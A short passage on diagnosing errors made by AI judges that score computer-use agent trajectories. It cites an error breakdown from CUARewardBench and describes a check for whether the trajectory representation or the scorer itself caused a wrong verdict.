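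Each sign can also come from a weak scorer. *CUARewardBench* examined 53 errors, of which nine came from misunderstood actions and one from missing evidence. The other 43 came from faulty reasoning, misread screenshots or a lack of knowledge about the software, and a different representation might not have prevented them. In one, the judge first identified the agent's decimal separator setting as correct, but its later reasoning led to the wrong verdict.

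When the scorer gets a trajectory wrong, the developer can check whether the representation caused the error by giving the scorer only the task and the step that decides the case. If the verdict is now right, the original representation left out that step or made it hard to find. If the verdict is still wrong, the developer needs a better scorer or clearer criteria.
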